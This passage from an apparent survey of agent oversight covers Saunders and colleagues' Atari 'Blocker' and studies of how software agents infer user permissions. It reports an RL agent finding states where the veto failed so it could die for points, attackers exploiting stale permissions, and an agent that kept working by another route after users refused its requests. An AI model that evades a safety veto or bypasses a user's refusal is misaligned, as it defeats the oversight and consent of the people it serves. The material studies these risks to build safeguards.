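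Road Runner was harder because the character can die in many ways and because dying can raise the agent's score. An agent that loses a life at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The death rate then rose almost to what it was without any oversight.

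Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike its training examples. The agent had no information about how the Blocker worked, but it was in effect searching for the unseen states in which the veto failed. It explored at random, and whenever it found a death that the Blocker missed, the extra points made it more likely to die that way again.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, to the rate in the table. But even one death per 10,000 frames would be unacceptable if each death were an irreversible error, and in a real kitchen the researchers would have discovered the labeling mistakes only after the accidents.

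The researchers also tested whether a penalty alone could replace the veto. Without the veto, agents that lost many points for each catastrophe never stopped causing them. In Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The agents kept attempting such actions until the researchers switched off both learning and random choice. A robot that continues to learn would therefore need the veto permanently.

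In all three games, the human could wait until a catastrophe was imminent and still prevent it with a single action, which favoured the method. Many errors can't be prevented this way, such as a robot's decision to carry a heavy pan it won't be able to put down safely. Preventing them would require a Blocker that recognizes danger much earlier.

### The cost of labelling

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time *C* that a Blocker requires as

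$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time a person needs for one observation, *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations, which gives about 4.4 hours.

Collecting the examples took little human time because the agent behaved badly at first. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break, or roughly 330 eight-hour working days. A household robot's owner would likewise have to watch longer to collect enough examples of danger if the robot started with a safer policy.

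Rare places have the same effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges from which it could fall. The researchers estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch all of them.

They suggest several ways to reduce the time people spend supervising. The agent could seek out catastrophes early, preferably in simulation, or people could explain why an action is dangerous instead of only blocking it. A person could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar territory and return when it approaches a new room. But the program that calls the person back must never overlook a new danger, which is the same problem as recognizing every unfamiliar state. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) pursues another of their suggestions by having the agent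 learn a model of its environment, so that people supervise it for less time.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a trained agent that decides when to interrupt a physical robot as it learns, chooses the correction and decides when to return control. This agent has more to do than Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, and it keeps learning alongside the robot, whereas the Blocker stayed fixed after its training. A human operator outside the learned system can still take over as a safety backup.

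## Software agents that reuse a user's earlier permissions

Software agents that book trips, buy things or send messages for a user have to make the same inference as the cup robot. Such an agent combines a language model with tools, which are outside services such as an email account, a bank or a travel site. Suppose a user has let the agent give a travel site their name and date of birth, and the site now requires a passport number. The user has never said whether the agent may share that number, so the agent must either ask or infer the answer from the user's earlier decisions.

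The state here consists of the user's request, the tool involved, and the data or money at stake. The agent's possible actions are to share the data, make the payment or refuse. The user's earlier permissions count as approval and their refusals as disapproval. A request is an unseen state if the user has never permitted or refused that combination of task, tool and data.

The software agent has two advantages over the robot. Its user can approve or reject an action before it happens, as in SPARC, and the agent can usually wait for an answer, because a half-finished booking is less urgent than a pan on a lit stove. But some of its errors are just as irreversible, such as giving a passport number to a dishonest site that stores it.

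### Predicting the user's answer

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how predictable people's permissions are. They recruited 205 people online and asked each of them 20 questions about whether an imaginary assistant could share data with a tool, such as a social security number with a tax program. For each piece of data, participants could always agree, agree once, refuse once or always refuse.

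The researchers then built a program that combines two ways of predicting these answers. In the first, a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, predicts the user's next answer from their earlier answers, age group, education, sex and attitudes to privacy, and gives a confidence score. The second is collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products. It represents each user and each kind of request as a list of numbers, learned so that users who answered alike get similar lists. It then multiplies the user's list by the request's list to estimate whether the user would agree. The program adds the estimates with the highest confidence to the text given to the language model.

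The combined program predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly. The table shows how its accuracy depends on the user's history. It converts the researchers' error rates into errors per 100 requests, of which users would have allowed 69 and refused 31.

| Earlier queries from this user | Accuracy | Wrongly granted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 9 | 24 |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 8 | 14 |
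| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 5 | 10 |
| None, with every request granted | 69.3% | 31 | 0 |

The first one to four queries raise accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, mostly by preventing wrong refusals. Wrong grants fall only from about 9 to 8 per 100. Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of safety, because a program that granted everything would be right more often than the program without any history.

With the longest history, the program makes about 15 errors per 100 requests. In 10 of them it withholds data that the user would have shared, which may lead to a failed booking or an extra question. In the other 5 it shares data against the user's wishes, which would happen about once a day if an assistant handled 20 such requests daily.

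The program can instead leave uncertain requests to the user. When Wu and colleagues accepted only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.91, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but 74.1% of requests went unanswered. At those rates, the program would answer about 26 of every 100 requests and get one or two of them wrong.

Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better under a strict threshold, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests. However, it cannot make predictions about kinds of data missing from its training set, so it cannot help with the least familiar requests.

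### Consistency in familiar contexts

Wu and colleagues found that people often make consistent permission choices within one area of life. About 85% of participants allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and smart-home tasks, compared with between 32% and 44% in shopping, finance and travel.

This consistency does not show how a person will answer in an area where they have never ruled. Suppose a user has allowed all of an assistant's 30 requests about films and music. The record fits a person who shares anything and a person who shares anything except financial data equally well. A single refusal to share a bank balance would separate the two, while thirty more approvals about music would not. Similarly, further approvals from the middle of the cup table would not reveal the danger at its edge.

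The 85.1% comes mainly from predicting answers within a subject area, which is easier than predicting them across areas. The researchers divided each person's questions into five groups and predicted the answers in each group from the other four, so the program could often use a person's answers about taxes to predict their answer about a bank account. A harder test would hold back all the finance answers and predict them from answers in the other areas.

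One participant's results suggest what might happen in such a test. This person generally shared data for smart-home, travel and health tasks but not for social, financial and shopping tasks. The program was right only 49.0% of the time, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it applied the person's habits from one group of tasks to the other. Many people are easier to predict, since 46.3% of participants allowed a similar share of requests in every area they answered about. But an assistant can't determine whether a new user is this consistent from answers in only one area.

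The errors are also more common where they matter more. The program was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, but right about payment details only 59.1% of the time. It was too cautious with payment details, refusing 87.5% of the requests users would have allowed. In social tasks, it granted 23.3% of the requests users would have refused.

### What a stored approval records

The program learned from "always" and "never" answers, and its accuracy was measured only on those. When the task needed the data, participants chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11% of the time. In the other 55% of cases, they declined to set a precedent and wanted the assistant to ask again next time.

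A program that learns to predict a user's answers correctly can also repeat the user's mistakes, such as oversharing. Some of the questions included data that the task did not need. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time.

In everyday use, approvals may reflect even less thought. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about AI assistants that edit files and run commands. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

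Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. A program trained on such a record could be right 93% of the time by always predicting approval, but it would miss every refusal. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so an agent shouldn't assume from them that the user wants future requests approved automatically.

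The practitioners distinguish between requests. About three quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 67.3% are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task. Nearly 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. They also consider whether they can undo an action. One interviewee keeps backups so that mistakes can be undone, so their permission to delete a file may depend on having a copy. An agent that stores only "deletion approved" won't have a record of that condition.

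### When the user's goals change

Users may change their minds even about choices they considered carefully. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied 19 computer scientists who used an agent that writes reports from scientific papers. Before each report, the agent proposed actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the user ticked the ones they wanted. The researchers collected 8,103 of these choices over five weeks, then had language models predict the latest choices from the earlier ones.

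The score was the average of two F1 scores, one for actions users chose and one for actions they rejected. Random guessing scored about 0.50, and always predicting "chosen" would score about 0.40. GPT-5 scored 0.614 with examples from all users and 0.683 with only the user's own history. It scored 0.600 when given as many examples as in the user's own history but drawn from all users, so the improvement came from using the user's own choices.

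Users' past choices were also better predictors than their descriptions of themselves. GPT-5 scored 0.603 when it used five rules each user had written about their ideal system. Adding the user's favourite research papers to the history lowered the score from 0.683 to 0.582.

Five months later, 18 of the users revisited four of their old queries. Their new choices matched their old ones with a score of only 0.672, close to GPT-5's 0.664 on the same queries. Individual users' scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. One user first wanted a report on fall detection to start with definitions because these suited the intended audience. Reading the same query later for their own use, they rejected the definitions because they already knew what a fall was.

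A better model could improve predictions for users whose choices are stable. It could not reliably predict that change in choices, because the record did not include who the report was for. These choices were about content, where the worst outcome was an unwanted section, and people may be more consistent when deciding who can see their passport.

### Rules written in advance

Users could state their wishes as rules instead of having a program infer them. Yan (2026) compared this approach with two others in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, each supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of email, travel and planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. Nobody had requested the other seven,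 which included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

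| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules written by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Written rules gave the weakest protection. The gap between rules and individual approval was statistically significant, but the gap between rules and automated review was no longer significant after Yan corrected for multiple tests. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through. Rules reduced the number of questions, but setting them took time. Overall, they saved 13 seconds compared with individual approval, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving might grow over a longer period, since people would set the rules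 only once.

The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left those decisions for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. Yan's study does not establish why people in this group approved more often. One possible reason is that those who most distrusted a category had already chosen "never", so the assistant did not ask them about it.

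The categories were also too broad for a firm rule. The airport ride and the lounge pass both involve spending a small amount on the same trip, but the user requested only the ride, so "allow" would permit both and "never" would block both. Local generalization fails here unless the state also includes what the user requested. Breadth was not the only problem, though. For private information, "never" would have blocked only unrequested actions in this study, but people could not know that in advance, and 23 of 35 still chose "ask".

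Stored refusals were unreliable too. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle several example actions. In the group with rules, participants later had to decide on 56 unrequested actions after answering "never" to the matching example, and they approved 24 of them. In those 24 cases, an agent that had stored the "never" would have refused something the user then allowed, while one that learned from the approval would have discarded a limit the user had stated minutes earlier. The study can't show which answer better reflected what participants wanted.

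Yan measured whether actions went beyond the request, not whether they were harmful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. But people also approved the permanent deletion in more than a third of cases, and in 59% of cases in the group with rules. No real money or files were at stake, so participants may have been less careful than they would be at home. Yan also assigned all the later recruits to the group with rules, although the results were similar without those recruits.

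### Narrower permissions

An agent can store a limited permission, such as paying one taxi company up to $40, which is narrower than a rule for all spending but covers more than a single payment. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, a program that turns each user decision into a reusable rule with a limited scope. In a study of 16 people, participants chose "always allow" 3.5 times as often when it applied to a limited scope as when it covered a whole tool. In recordings of 50 real sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 actions that crossed the limits.

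Permissions can also widen gradually. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built a programming agent that uses 13 features to decide when to ask the developer, including the size of a change, its security risk and the numbers of earlier approvals and refusals. After the developer approves five edits to a minor file, the agent is less likely to ask about that file again. In an unseen state, such as when it is about to read a file for the first time, it still asks, even if the developer has approved nearly everything else.

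The test of this method was very small and used invented developers. For a cautious developer, another language model judged that an agent should ask before four of the eleven operations. The new agent asked before all four and before two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked before only two of the four. For a permissive developer, the new agent asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

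A narrow permission works like the Similarity rule for robots when it uses exact matching, because it applies only where the chosen features agree. Software has the advantage of reading a recipient, an amount or a folder name exactly, whereas a robot has to recognize the edge of a table in an image. But a program can't always determine what a tool does. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools into categories by their names and descriptions. If a user had set a category to "never", the model's mistakes would have let through 14% of the tools that belonged in it.

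Other relevant facts may not appear in the request, such as whether the tool's owner is still honest or the user still has the same purpose. A stored permission is evidence only that this user once accepted this action, for this task and with this tool. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), a study of eight agents in commercial use, found that attackers could exploit permissions after the circumstances that justified them had changed, and that matching requests more precisely reduced this risk but did not remove it.

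Users of these agents need a way to withdraw permissions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others update their rules from the user's decisions but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the updates. Commercial agents generally did better, but when the researchers tested Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they found no way within the app to revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened.

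Refusals raise a different problem, because an agent may reach the same result by another route. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from a programming agent. The agent then stopped asking but continued the task, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new method respected the refusals. Similarly, after a person disapproves of one push, a robot can still drop the cup with a different one. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users rule out a whole approach, such as anything that requires a password, as well as a single action, such as an attempt to read the password file.
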